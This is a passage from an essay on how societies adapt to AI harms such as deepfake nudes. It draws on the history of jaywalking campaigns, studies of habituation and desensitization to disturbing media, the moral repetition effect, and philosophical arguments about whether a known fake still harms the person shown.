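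Deaths rose steeply as drivers ignored such limits. 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, a radio documentary featuring Norton, puts the 1923 toll at 17,000 to 18,000. Three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and half of the pedestrians killed in cities were children under 16. Cities held safety parades with floats depicting cars as demons, and bereaved parents dedicated monuments to their children.

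Many people wanted a technical safeguard, the governor, which limits how fast a car's engine can drive it, whoever is at the wheel. In Cincinnati, 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law requiring governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and other motoring interests paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it by a wide margin in November 1923. Still, in a 1926 survey of police chiefs, 318 favoured governors and 161 opposed them.

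The vote frightened the industry, which set out to change what the public thought streets were for. Its most useful tool was the word "jaywalker". A jay was a bumpkin, so a jaywalker was a bumpkin who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they had just jaywalked, and that cutting corners had been safe in the days of horses but "conditions have changed!" In a New York safety parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped into a clown who played the jaywalker. Detroit schoolchildren publicly tried a twelve-year-old for jaywalking and sentenced him to wash blackboards for a week.

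The car industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. A national association of car manufacturers gave reporters blank accident forms, collected the completed ones, decided who had been at fault, and sent the statistics back for publication. Before the first forms came in, George Graham, one of the association's leaders, had announced that most would show the pedestrian was to blame. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had observed that it was "now the fashion" to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90 per cent of accidents, and he suspected that this was a smokescreen.

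Los Angeles combined the new norm with a law that became a model for the country. Police there had already tried ordering people not to cross diagonally, but pedestrians ignored them. The city then adopted a stricter code, which took effect in January 1925, and this time the local automobile club prepared the public. Every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks on the new rules in the week before enforcement began. At first the police mostly blew whistles instead of making arrests, and offenders had to walk back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. By 1930 most Americans agreed that a busy street belonged to vehicles except at crossings, although many still crossed wherever they thought it safe.

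The new norm fits Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation, since it was meant to reduce deaths while leaving the cars alone. It probably saved some lives, because children who stay on the pavement are less likely to be hit, but Norton's evidence covers words, campaigns and court cases and does not measure the effect on deaths. Nationally, deaths did not fall while the norm was taking hold. Norton estimates that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929. If no year up to 1923 had more than 18,000 deaths, the remaining six years must have averaged at least 23,000. There were more cars by then, and the toll might have been higher still without the campaigns.

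They did fall later. For Britain, Bernardi and colleagues credit speed limits, road safety campaigns and greater caution among pedestrians. They do not say how much each contributed, or how much safer vehicles and roads helped, so their example cannot show what changed behaviour would have achieved alone. Better brakes, tyres and headlights help drivers avoid someone who steps out. Signals, barriers and separate footpaths keep pedestrians and traffic apart even when people are careless. Los Angeles went beyond ridicule too. Its voters approved a bond issue for pedestrian tunnels near schools, and the automobile club chose the first forty sites.

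Strictly speaking, a tunnel is adaptation because it leaves the car unchanged, while brakes correspond to safeguards inside an AI model. But both are engineering, and neither requires anyone to change their attitude. A government can also set a standard for new cars and wait for the old ones to wear out. That approach doesn't work for an image generator with published weights, because downloaded copies last indefinitely.

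Norton's history is therefore the less comfortable precedent. Cincinnati voters considered a technical safeguard, but the businesses it would have affected argued successfully against it. Those businesses then promoted adaptation instead, and expected pedestrians to do the adapting. We cannot tell from a falling death rate who should bear that burden, and the rate leaves out harms such as children losing a place to play.

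### Alarm that fades

A more reassuring reading of history is that people always panic about new technology and usually turn out to have worried too much. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes many examples that fit this reading. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and she compared many of the children's listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Parents today might welcome radio drama as an alternative to the phone. Critics had earlier said similar things about novels, and later said them about comic books, television and video games.

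Orben describes a four-stage cycle of worry about new technologies. The public becomes worried about a technology, often because its spread coincides with some other social change. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and they ask scientists for an answer. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they begin again with crude questions, such as whether the new device harms all children alike. Before they reach useful answers, everyone's attention moves to a newer technology and the cycle starts again.

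This cycle is an equally good reason to distrust both alarm and calm as measures of harm. In Orben's account, people stopped asking about radio because they had begun asking about television, and evidence did not settle the earlier worries. A technology that did lasting damage could drop out of the news in the same way. The car nearly did, as outrage at motorists faded during the 1920s while the number of deaths rose.

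Also, most of her cases concern diffuse effects on children's health or character, where a researcher must separate the influence of a comic book from everything else in a child's life. With a car accident or a fake nude of a named girl, there is much less doubt about whether somebody was harmed and what caused it. Many vague fears did not come true, but we can infer little from that about injuries people can already point to.

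Orben suggests that governments act early on incomplete evidence, watch the results and revise the policy, rather than wait for the panic to pass. She draws on the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are plain, society has arranged itself around it and changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended favouring technologies that are easy to correct. Orben's advice suits a hosted AI model fairly well, but if a model's weights are public, only the surrounding laws and habits can still be revised.

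### What a court ruling did to expectations

Histories of cameras and cars can show that norms changed, but they rarely show how ordinary people's views moved from year to year. There is some direct evidence of this for privacy. American courts decide whether a police search needs a warrant partly by asking what privacy people reasonably expect. Many judges and scholars have worried that this is circular, because people may expect whatever the courts last told them. The legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested this worry using *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court ruled unanimously on 25 June 2014 that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Few had predicted such a sweeping decision, and it led the evening news on two national networks.

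Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed about 700 American adults two weeks before the ruling and a fresh sample of about 750 a week after it. They surveyed larger samples one and two years later. Each person considered eight ways police might search an arrested person's phone, such as reading a list of recent calls, and said whether each would require a warrant. Respondents also rated, from one to five, whether the arrested person would expect the search. The researchers scored these ratings so that a higher number meant a greater expectation of privacy.

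| Survey | Phone searches thought to need a warrant | Expectation of privacy (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks before | 66% | 2.79 |
| One week after | 72% | 3.00 |
| One year after | 66% | 2.74 |
| Two years after | 65% | 2.78 |

The ruling shifted opinion slightly, but only among the 40% who said they had heard of the case, and the effect disappeared within a year. Views on searches of cars, bags and bodies did not change, nor did views on tracking a car by satellite. People who learned that phones had legal protection evidently did not draw a wider lesson about privacy.

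This is limited evidence about AI. The decision gave people more privacy, and they might react differently to losing some. Few respondents had ever been arrested, so they were imagining the situation. Two years is also short compared with the two decades in Norton's history, and Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that expectations may shift over a generation as people notice what the police do. Their surveys contain one hint of such a shift. Between 2014 and 2016, people became somewhat less inclined to say that police would violate reasonable expectations of privacy by remotely switching on a laptop's webcam or using facial recognition at a sports event. The ruling cannot explain a change in that direction, though small differences between the samples might.

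The result matches what happened in Los Angeles, where pedestrians changed their habits only after radio talks, school lessons and public embarrassment were added to the rule. A legislature that bans fake intimate images should not expect the ban alone to change what teenagers think of making them, though the threat of punishment may still deter some.

### Speed, scale and the named target

In both histories, the new rules fell on the people they were easiest to enforce against. For the misuse of portraits, these were advertisers, who had done the harm and whose names appeared on the advertisements. On the streets, they were pedestrians, whom police could stop on the spot. The effect of new rules for AI therefore depends heavily on who can be identified and held responsible when a model causes damage. Someone who makes a fake picture at home and posts it under a false name can be identified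 only through an investigation, if at all.

AI may also leave societies less time to adjust. Kodak took 17 years to sell 1.2 million cameras, while people download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. This comparison overstates AI's adoption, since one person may download a model repeatedly and never use it. Fast adoption is also not new, since the number of American radios rose from 6,000 to 1.5 million between 1922 and 1923. But radios did much the same thing in 1940 as in 1923, whereas image generators can improve a great deal in the time a legislature takes to pass one bill.

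The scale of misuse differs more clearly. A Kodak owner had to be near the person he wanted to photograph, and had 100 exposures before the camera went back to the factory. Strangers there would see his pictures, which may have discouraged him from taking some. Comstock's photographer had to cut and join photographs by hand. Someone with an image generator on a home computer doesn't need skill or to be near the person, can make a practically unlimited number of attempts, and can keep the results private.

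The largest difference may be in how well potential victims can protect themselves. A careless driver endangers whoever is in the road, and pedestrians could lower that risk by keeping to the pavement, whether or not it was fair to expect that of them. Bathers could avoid resorts where cameras were known to be a problem. But the maker of a fake nude usually targets a particular person, often someone he knows, and she need not have gone anywhere or done anything. Advice to put fewer pictures online, the modern version of the warning about negatives, may not protect her because he may need only one school photograph.

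## What does repeated exposure do to people?

Being photographed by strangers came to feel ordinary once enough people owned a Kodak. If the public gets used to fake pictures and cloned voices in the same way, part of their harm might fade without any new law or filter. But getting used to them can also have unwelcome effects. Someone who sees fake videos every day for a year may become less upset by them, but also less angry at the people who make them and less careful about checking what she sees. Distress, disapproval and vigilance can each change separately, and society would gain most if distress fell while the other two held up.

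Psychologists have mostly studied these effects one at a time, using material that has little to do with AI, such as news of bombings, rocket fire and corporate scandals. Their results still give some idea of what to expect.

### Habituation, sensitization and exposure therapy

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Someone who moves next to a railway line may wake at every train in the first week and later sleep through them all. Habituation is the simplest cause of desensitization, though people can also grow calmer by finding excuses for what they see. Sensitization is the opposite effect, in which an earlier exposure makes the next response stronger. A driver who has been in a crash may flinch at squealing brakes for months. *Variability in the psychological impact of four waves of COVID-19* (Chan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats the two as potentially competing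 hypotheses about long disasters and cites research supporting each.

Exposure therapy treats fear through repeated contact, but the conditions of that contact may also matter. A patient who is terrified of dogs might approach them in stages, first looking at photographs, then watching a dog through a window, and eventually stroking a calm one while the therapist stands beside her. She has chosen to do this, she knows what is coming, and she can stop. Each step also teaches her that nothing bad happens.

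Someone who opens a group chat and finds a beheading video has none of the protections of exposure therapy. She did not choose to see it, there is no gradual build-up, and nobody is there to help. Exposure therapy for a fear of dogs also works because the dog is less dangerous than the patient believes. A pensioner who loses her fear of callers claiming to be from her bank is at greater risk, because some of them are thieves.

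Animal research suggests that predictability matters too. *Intensity and exposure proximity as determinants of differential stress-related health outcomes* (Lebow, Rotkopf et al., 2026) cites experiments in which animals habituated to a stressor that recurred at the same intensity. The animals' stress hormones stayed high for days after unpredictable stressors.

### Distress after attacks seen on a screen

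Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon in April 2013. *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2014) reports a survey of 4,675 American adults, including 846 in Boston and 941 in New York, taken two to four weeks later. Respondents estimated how many hours a day they had spent on coverage of the bombings in the first week, counting television, radio, print, news sites and social media. The more hours they reported, the more symptoms of acute stress they had. Spending six or more hours a day on coverage predicted acute stress better than having been at the scene. New Yorkers, some 200 miles away, were about as stressed as Bostonians.

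If viewers habituated quickly, later showings of the same explosion should have added no stress. But the survey cannot show that the coverage caused the stress, because people who are already frightened may watch more of it. The same three researchers accept this limit in a review of the field, *It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024). Their long-running studies had data on people's mental health from before the events, and the association between coverage and stress remained after they adjusted for it, so long-standing anxiety is probably not the whole explanation. Some people may still have been more distressed by the bombing itself and then looked for more news.

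The content of the coverage seemed to matter as well as the amount. Among people who had followed the news for the same number of hours, those who had often seen bloody images of the bombings still had more post-traumatic symptoms six months later, more fear of terrorism and more trouble with daily life. People in Boston and New York who had watched earlier disasters live, such as the September 11 attacks and the Sandy Hook school shooting, were more stressed after the marathon bombings than people who had not, which suggests that earlier exposure had sensitized them.

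The team then followed a national sample for several years and through several violent tragedies, including the 2016 attack on Pulse, a gay nightclub in Florida, where a gunman killed almost 50 people. People who took in more coverage of one tragedy became more distressed and worried more about the future. They then watched more coverage of the next tragedy and felt worse again. This pattern is the best evidence in the review that repeated exposure can build up distress over years. It also partly supports the sceptic's point about Boston, because distress also led people to watch more coverage.

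Most people who see terrible news recover. After September 11, 17% of a national sample living outside New York City reported acute stress symptoms, and six months later 6% still had high levels of post-traumatic symptoms. But recovering from one event is different from habituation, which would make the next event easier to bear.

People may also be less disturbed by a picture if they know it is not real. Holman and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobach and Weaver (2012) in which participants looked at bloody photographs from a standard research collection. The experimenters told some participants that the pictures were real. Others saw the same pictures with false Hollywood copyright notices and were told that they were fake. Men rated the supposed fakes as less negative, but women rated the pictures as equally negative in both cases.

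The experiment tested what people thought of the pictures, not how upset they felt afterwards. The participants were a fairly small group of student volunteers, and the pictures showed gore rather than, say, a fake nude of someone they knew. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a "fake" label removes an image's effect for everyone. Viewers of a horror film can calm themselves by thinking about the special effects, but it is unclear whether they can do the same with an AI picture that looks exactly like a news photograph.

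### Rocket fire and the case for habituation

Better evidence of habituation comes from Israel, where rockets from Gaza have hit the nearest towns since 2001. In *Traumatization or Habituation?*, Stein, Levin and colleagues (2018) surveyed residents of areas under high and medium rocket fire four times over four years, before, close to, during and after a major escalation. Those with more exposure before the escalation had fewer post-traumatic symptoms during the heaviest shelling, which suggests that they had got used to it. But on several measures of personal exposure, people with more exposure had more symptoms. People may therefore get somewhat used to living in a town under fire but still be harmed by direct contact with the violence.

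A more recent study, *The cost of ongoing war* (Aloni, Harwood-Gross and Lambez, 2026), found no sign of habituation. It surveyed 264 Israelis four to six weeks after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, and again several months later. Their average score on a 0-to-33 scale of reactions to continuing danger rose from 12.45 to 21.91, even though rocket alerts fell from 7,918 in October 2023 to an average of 629 a month during the second survey.

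The study used a convenience sample that was 87% women, and about half of the original participants had dropped out. The scale counts exhaustion, anger and a sense of betrayal as well as fear, so the total score does not show which of them rose. A person could have got used to the sirens and still been worn out by months of war and worry about the hostages.

Lebow and colleagues studied a much larger sample, using the health records of 208,625 adults in southern and central Israel. They grouped people by how long residents have to reach a shelter when a siren sounds: 15 seconds nearest Gaza, 30 to 60 seconds farther away, and 90 seconds in the least exposed areas. Before October 2023, up to 46% of women aged 46 to 64 in the 30-second zone had a stress-related psychiatric diagnosis. From 2021 to 2023, their rate was significantly higher than that of women the same age in the 15-second zone,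 who had lived with the heaviest threat for longest. After 7 October, when attackers crossed the border and killed or kidnapped residents, the rate rose by far the most in the 15-second zone, where it reached 66% among women aged 46 to 64.

The lower earlier figure near the border might reflect habituation, but it has other possible explanations. People are diagnosed only if they see a doctor, and those who coped worst may have moved away before the psychiatric records begin in 2015. Some women in the nearest zone were already taking more antidepressants than women in the safest zone.

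The American and Israeli findings are compatible if people habituate mainly to threats that keep the same form and that they have a routine for handling. When a siren sounds near Gaza, residents know where the shelter is and roughly how long to stay there. That routine was of little use during the invasion, which was a different kind of event. The American viewers saw a new tragedy each time, had no warning, and could do little except watch. The animal experiments also fit this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly.

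If the explanation is right, getting used to one AI harm may give little protection against the next. Someone who has learned to shrug off clumsy scam emails may still panic when a scammer calls using an AI clone of her grandson's voice. Because the technology changes quickly, the public may keep facing harms it has not had time to get used to.

### People who see disturbing material for a living

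Content moderators decide whether to remove posts that users or software have reported as harmful. They may make thousands of these decisions in a shift, and some see violence and sexual abuse every day. If repeated exposure to this material reliably reduced distress, the moderators with the most exposure should be among the least distressed.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, found that more frequent exposure to distressing content was associated with worse mental health among 160 moderators at an international company that employs about 200. Those who saw such content daily scored 4.68 points higher on a 40-point scale of psychological distress than those who saw it less than monthly. They also scored 8.90 points higher on a scale of secondary trauma (trauma symptoms in people who witness the suffering of others) that runs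 from 17 to 85. Of the whole group, 24.4% had moderate to severe distress.

Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm. But moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly scored only about 0.2 points higher on each scale than those who saw it less often. Almost all of the difference was between moderators who saw it daily and everyone else.

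The survey was also taken at a single moment, so it cannot show how anyone changed over time. Spence and DeMarco measured exposure by how often moderators saw content they found distressing. A moderator who had got used to gore might not have counted it and would then have appeared in a low-exposure group, making exposure look more harmful than it is. The worst-affected moderators may already have quit, which would bias the result the other way. The average respondent had been in the job for less than two years.

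*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs and found little change in their psychological outcomes over time, in either direction. The company gave them regular resilience training during paid hours, teaching practical ways to calm down and cope with stress.

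| Average score | First 3 months in the job | Months 5–10 | Months 11–16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secondary traumatic stress (10–50) | 21.10 | 21.50 | 21.16 |
| Burnout (10–50) | 17.50 | 18.65 | 18.02 |
| Resilience (0–40) | 35.49 | 34.83 | 34.87 |

Secondary stress did not change significantly, while burnout rose slightly and resilience fell slightly. The moderators became neither steadily more traumatised nor steadily less affected. The training may have helped, but there was no untrained group for comparison. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits that suit the work, and only 131 of the 311 moderators supplied data for the last period. All the researchers work for the company. The first survey came after an average of two months in the job, so it would have missed any habituation in the first few weeks.

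Police staff describe this kind of early change. In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, Denk-Florea, Gancz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 22 employees of an English police force, most of them technicians who search seized devices for evidence such as images of child abuse. Twelve talked about becoming desensitized. One investigator had felt physically sick at first, but after a few weeks of the work felt almost nothing and "would happily eat sandwiches while doing it."

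Staff who had grown calm about familiar material still reacted strongly to new kinds, and one technician found the work much harder after having children. Nineteen of the 22 also reported intrusive images or thoughts, so a person could feel little while viewing the evidence and still be unable to keep it out of mind later. The sample was small and the findings rely on self-reports, but the Israeli records show similar limits to this calm.

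Habituation also involves harm, as it did for the investigator, who first felt ill for weeks. Holman and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which even brief viewing of traumatic scenes activated fear circuits, and this activity was associated with later flashbacks. Parents can teach their children what to do with a disturbing video, but they cannot pass on their own dulled reaction to it, so each child who gets a phone has to go through habituation from the beginning.

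### Vigilance

People can become emotionally calmer without becoming careless. Five of the 22 police staff had become more protective or mildly paranoid, though more than half of the group described becoming desensitized. After the Boston bombings, people who had seen a larger number of bloody images were more afraid of future terrorism. So exposure can leave people more watchful, but a general fear of terrorism does little to help anyone judge a particular risk.

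The effect also depends on what people see. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* reports separate measures of distress, physical reactions and perceived threat around the first anniversary of the Boston bombings. The association between news coverage and changes in these measures depended on the coverage's emotional tone, which was generally positive at the time. We therefore can't predict how watchful people will become just from how often they see a subject.

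Cases in which people worry less while the danger remains are the hardest to interpret. Chan and colleagues analysed 60,775 sessions of a free online counselling service for young people in Hong Kong, from January 2019 to January 2021. In the first three waves of COVID-19, clients tended to mention the disease more when case numbers rose, but in the fourth wave this link disappeared. A statistical model trained on the earlier waves predicted that mentions would rise to about 150 a week, but the actual number was lower.

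Chan and colleagues suggest that people had habituated, and that this could be a form of resilience. But the total number of counselling sessions also dropped at about that time. The transcripts also do not show whether the young people kept wearing masks or avoiding crowds. Their calm was a clear gain if they did, but it might have helped the virus spread if they had stopped taking precautions.

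Some measures of distress also count vigilance as a symptom. A woman near the Gaza border who sleeps lightly and listens for sirens may score as more traumatised, although her alertness could save her life. According to Chan and colleagues, Stein's team thought some early symptoms in their study were useful responses to danger. A falling score can therefore mean that people feel better, that they have lowered their guard, or both.

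For many AI harms, people may be able to stay careful without staying afraid. Someone who always hangs up and calls her bank on the number printed on her card is protected from a cloned voice even if the call doesn't worry her. People have to learn this habit through advice or practice, and receiving many scam calls may not teach it.

### The moral repetition effect

Repeated exposure can also make people judge a wrong less harshly. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 participants rated wrongs such as sharing fake news and business misconduct. Participants rated a wrong as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already read a description of it. Repeated descriptions upset them less, and people who were less upset judged less harshly. The effect disappeared when participants were told to base their judgments on reason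 instead of emotion.

In earlier laboratory studies, people judged wrongdoing less unethical after reading about it repeatedly, but the readings were only minutes apart. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* tested whether this also happens in daily life. For 15 days, Pillai, Fazio and Effron texted 607 American adults five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, repeating some more often than others. On the sixteenth day, participants rated eight repeated wrongs and eight new ones from 0 to 100, where 100 meant extremely unethical. The repeated wrongs averaged 79.40 and the new ones 80.85.

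Psychologists often express such a difference as d<sub>z</sub>, the average difference divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the difference varies from person to person. By convention, a d<sub>z</sub> of 0.2 is a small effect. The text-message study found 0.12, about half of what similar headlines had produced in the laboratory.

When many outlets or people repeat a story, readers may infer that the wrong is infamous and judge it more harshly. Later experiments, described in the supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, tested this possibility. In one experiment each headline came from a different news outlet, and in another a different social media user had shared it each time, but condemnation still fell in both.

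| Experiment | Participants | How the wrong was repeated | Fall in rating (out of 100) | d<sub>z</sub> |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effron, two of the seven experiments | 1,261 | Same description, minutes apart | about 3 | 0.25 |
| Pillai and colleagues | 607 | Text messages over 15 days | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings*, first replication | 1,003 | Different news outlets | 1.9 | 0.11 |
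| *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings*, second replication | 807 | Different social media users | 3.1 | 0.15 |

The average effect in these later experiments was smaller than in Effron's originals, as the infamy theory predicts. But the difference was only just statistically significant, and in the experiment with social media users the rating fell by as many points as in the originals. People in that experiment judged no more strictly when they imagined their ratings appearing on social media for others to see.

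More repetition makes judgments milder still, but by less and less. Pillai and colleagues found that the pattern roughly fits this formula:

change in rating = −0.80 × ln(number of times seen)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly. Seeing a wrong a second time lowers the rating by about 0.55 points, while the sixteenth viewing lowers it by only 0.05. Sixteen viewings lower it by 2.2 points in all. Nobody has tested the formula at a thousand viewings, but if it held, the rating would fall by only 5.5 points, and most people would still consider the wrong serious.

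Reduced anger accounted for about two-thirds of the effect in the text-message study. A smaller part arose because repeated wrongs seemed less unusual, and people judged less unusual wrongs more mildly. This could matter for AI fakes if a flood of them gives the impression that everybody makes them. Participants also rated repeated headlines as more likely to be true than new ones (51.12 versus 47.33 out of 100), although all of them were false. This loss of vigilance could make it harder for the public to find out what is true.

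These experiments used written descriptions, mainly of corporate misconduct, and may not predict reactions to a fake video of a classmate. Still, their results suggest that a few weeks of repeated exposure probably wouldn't lead people to accept a serious wrong. Effron also points out that as more people hear about a wrong, more people become outraged, even though each person who keeps hearing about it becomes less so. Publicity could therefore increase total condemnation for a while.

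### Relief for viewers and the cost to others

Viewers' anger falls, which makes fakes easier for them to bear but may also weaken the condemnation that deters people from making fakes. If desensitization cut the average loss per fake by 10%, an increase of just over 11% in the number of fakes would cancel the gain. None of these experiments measured whether milder judgments lead to more offending, so the size of this risk is unknown. The ratings changed only slightly, which suggests the risk might be modest, but deterrence can depend on a few people being angry enough to report an offender or end a friendship.

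Rules may preserve some of the condemnation that would otherwise be lost as people's anger fades. When Effron's participants relied on reason, they judged repeated wrongs as harshly as new ones, and a school or court that sets penalties in advance depends less on how angry anyone feels that day. But it still needs someone to complain, and legislators are more likely to pass a law when voters are angry.

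Nearly all of this evidence concerns viewers, not the people depicted. The Israeli residents were in danger themselves, but from rockets. The other studies mostly followed people who watched, removed or read about something that had happened to somebody else. Viewers' habituation may not carry over to the people depicted, because reactions tend to be stronger in people who are closer to the victim, and the person shown in a fake is the victim. After the Pulse shooting, LGBTQ+ and Hispanic Americans reported more acute stress than others, and people who were both reported even more. A woman who has seen hundreds of fakes of strangers may be just as shaken by the first one of herself, especially if her colleagues have seen it too.

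## If everyone knows sexual images can be faked, does a fake still harm?

The philosopher Thomas Wells has argued that a fake nude picture should trouble nobody much once people think clearly about how easy such pictures are to make. In outline, his argument is this:

1. Anybody can now make a realistic sexual image of anybody else with almost no effort.
2. Everybody knows this, and everybody knows that everybody knows it.
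3. A sexual image of someone therefore reveals nothing about her.
4. The fitting response to such an image is a shrug.

If enough people reacted this way, the new norm would protect people even when nobody can trace who made an image or recall the software they used.

The first premise is hard to dispute. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports a survey that Thorn, an American child-protection charity, ran in autumn 2024 among 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. (A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording of a real person doing or saying something they never did or said.) Only 24 respondents admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else. Of these, 71% had found the tools through social media and 53% through a search engine.

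The argument also requires a premise missing from the outline, that a sexual image harms the person it shows mainly through what viewers come to believe about her. Without that premise, the fourth step does not follow from the third, because an image might hurt her even if it does not change what viewers believe about her.

### What a viewer can infer

Suppose that 95% of sexual images in circulation were authentic before image generators arrived, that only 5% are now, and that viewers cannot tell real images from fakes. The chance that any given image is authentic has then fallen from 95% to 5%. On these invented figures, fakes have removed most of an image's value as evidence.

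But 5% can be higher than the viewer's estimate before seeing the picture. Imagine a town of 1,000 women, ten of whom have had a real nude picture leaked. Others have had a fake made of them, and no woman has more than one picture in circulation. Beforehand, a viewer should think it 1% likely that a particular woman is among the ten. The table shows how likely he should think this is after seeing a picture of her.

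| Women with a fake in circulation | Chance that a given picture is authentic |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 190 | 5% |
| 990 | 1% |

With 190 fakes, the picture raises his estimate from 1% to 5%. It leaves his estimate unchanged only in the last row, where every woman in town has a picture in circulation, so he would expect to find one of her. Wells's third premise is therefore too strong for any society where most people have not yet had a fake made of them.

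Even a small suspicion can harm the person pictured. A school choosing between two equally good applicants for a teaching job might quietly reject the one with the pictures, even if it thought there was only a 5% chance that they were real. The viewer's estimate also depends on what proportion of such pictures he thinks are fake. If he assumes that only half are, he will think this one is 50% likely to be authentic, whatever the true proportion.

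### Is the knowledge common?

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Wells is right to ask for common knowledge rather than knowledge alone. A headteacher who is sure that a picture of a teacher is fake may still ask her to leave if he expects parents to believe it. She is no safer when every parent privately doubts the picture but thinks the others believe it.

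Among Thorn's respondents, 41% had heard the term "deepfake nudes", but only 31% of those under 18 had. These figures probably understate what people know, since a teenager can know about apps that undress people in photographs without knowing the term. The survey is also two years old, and the subject has had a great deal of publicity since.

The same survey has better evidence on the second half of the premise, what people think others know. Of the 988 respondents who said deepfake nudes harm the person shown, 25% gave as a reason that viewers believe the images are real. A 13-year-old boy explained that few people can tell the difference. A 15-year-old girl wrote that victims "can't just deny it because their face is most likely on it." These young people know such pictures can be fake, but they don't expect everyone else to take this into account.

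Most people are poor at spotting fakes. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British study in which participants had to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. Only 21.6% succeeded, while random guessing would give 20%. This does not weaken Wells's argument, which works best if nobody can tell real from fake. The danger comes from people who wrongly trust their ability to spot fakes, because they will treat a good fake as proof.

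### Harm without belief

The unstated premise about belief is weaker, because images can influence people who know they are fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that deepfake videos swayed even participants who said they believed a warning that the video was fake. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that politicians lost support even among viewers who suspected the footage was fake, and that fact-checks did not repair all of the damage.

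Those were mostly not sexual images, and knowing that an image is fake may help even less when it is sexual. In a study of attitudes to deepfakes, the legal scholar Kugler and a colleague, Pace, found that labelling a non-sexual video as fake made it seem less harmful to respondents, but the label made no such difference for a sexual video.

The person in the picture always knows it is fake, so false belief cannot explain her distress. Fisher (2026), in *How AI-generated sexual images cause real harm*, compares her reaction to the fear people feel when they look down from a tall building, even though they know they are safe. Philosophers call such emotions "recalcitrant" because they persist despite the person's beliefs. Fisher's main example comes from early 2026, when users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, undress women in photographs or show them covered in blood and bruises.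 Some users dismissed the pictures as no more real than a cartoon. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament whom users targeted, told the BBC that of course she knew the images were AI, but "viscerally inside it's very, very realistic".

Wells could reply that nobody who fears heights concludes from this that tall buildings are dangerous. A fear can be real and still be something to get over. But a building's height is not a message to anyone, whereas somebody chose to make a picture of Asato and put it where she and others would see it. She may be wrong to feel exposed, in the sense that nobody has seen her body, and still be right to think that a stranger set out to humiliate her.

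### Pictures made to humiliate

Feminist critics see this intention as central to the wrong. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues that makers often aim to control how a woman appears to others, whether or not anyone is deceived. In 2018, people circulated a pornographic deepfake of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub to punish her for her outspokenness. According to Mahr, few believed the video was real, but Ayyub still received a torrent of sexual abuse and rape threats. Her case comes close to a natural test of Wells's argument, because most viewers had reached the conclusion he recommends and she suffered anyway.

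AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a similar case from the Grok episode. A woman called Julie opened the replies to her posts on X and found realistic nude pictures of herself. More than 20 accounts had posted them, and she thought the accounts looked like a coordinated network with few real people behind it. Anyone running such a network would hardly care whether she had really posed for the pictures.

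Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call this kind of treatment "virtual domination". They describe forum users who casually requested videos of a particular actress in a particular sex act. Some requested videos of their own former girlfriends. These users knew the videos were fake, since they had ordered them. A generic fake woman would have been easier to supply, so they evidently cared whom they had power over.

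A disbelieved fake can also force its target to talk about it. Rini and Cohen retell an American political legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson tells an aide to spread the rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. The aide objects that nobody will believe it, and Johnson replies that he wants to make the man deny it. In their modern version, the rumour is a deepfake. Most people realise it is probably fake, but comedians joke about it and reporters keep hinting at it until the politician holds a press conference to deny it. Rini and Cohen count this as a harm in itself, because someone has compelled the politician to speak on a subject he had every reason to avoid.

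If people really shrugged off the fake, he wouldn't need to hold the press conference. But the public in this story already knows what Wells wants it to know, and people still laugh. Whether they shrug depends on their manners as well as their beliefs, and Wells's argument gives them a reason to change only their beliefs.

### Consent to an image

Other philosophers look for a wrong that would remain even if nobody meant to humiliate anyone. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) asks on what ground a person shown in a deepfake can object to it. A common explanation of what is wrong with child pornography is that somebody had to abuse a child to make it, but making a deepfake need not involve any such act.

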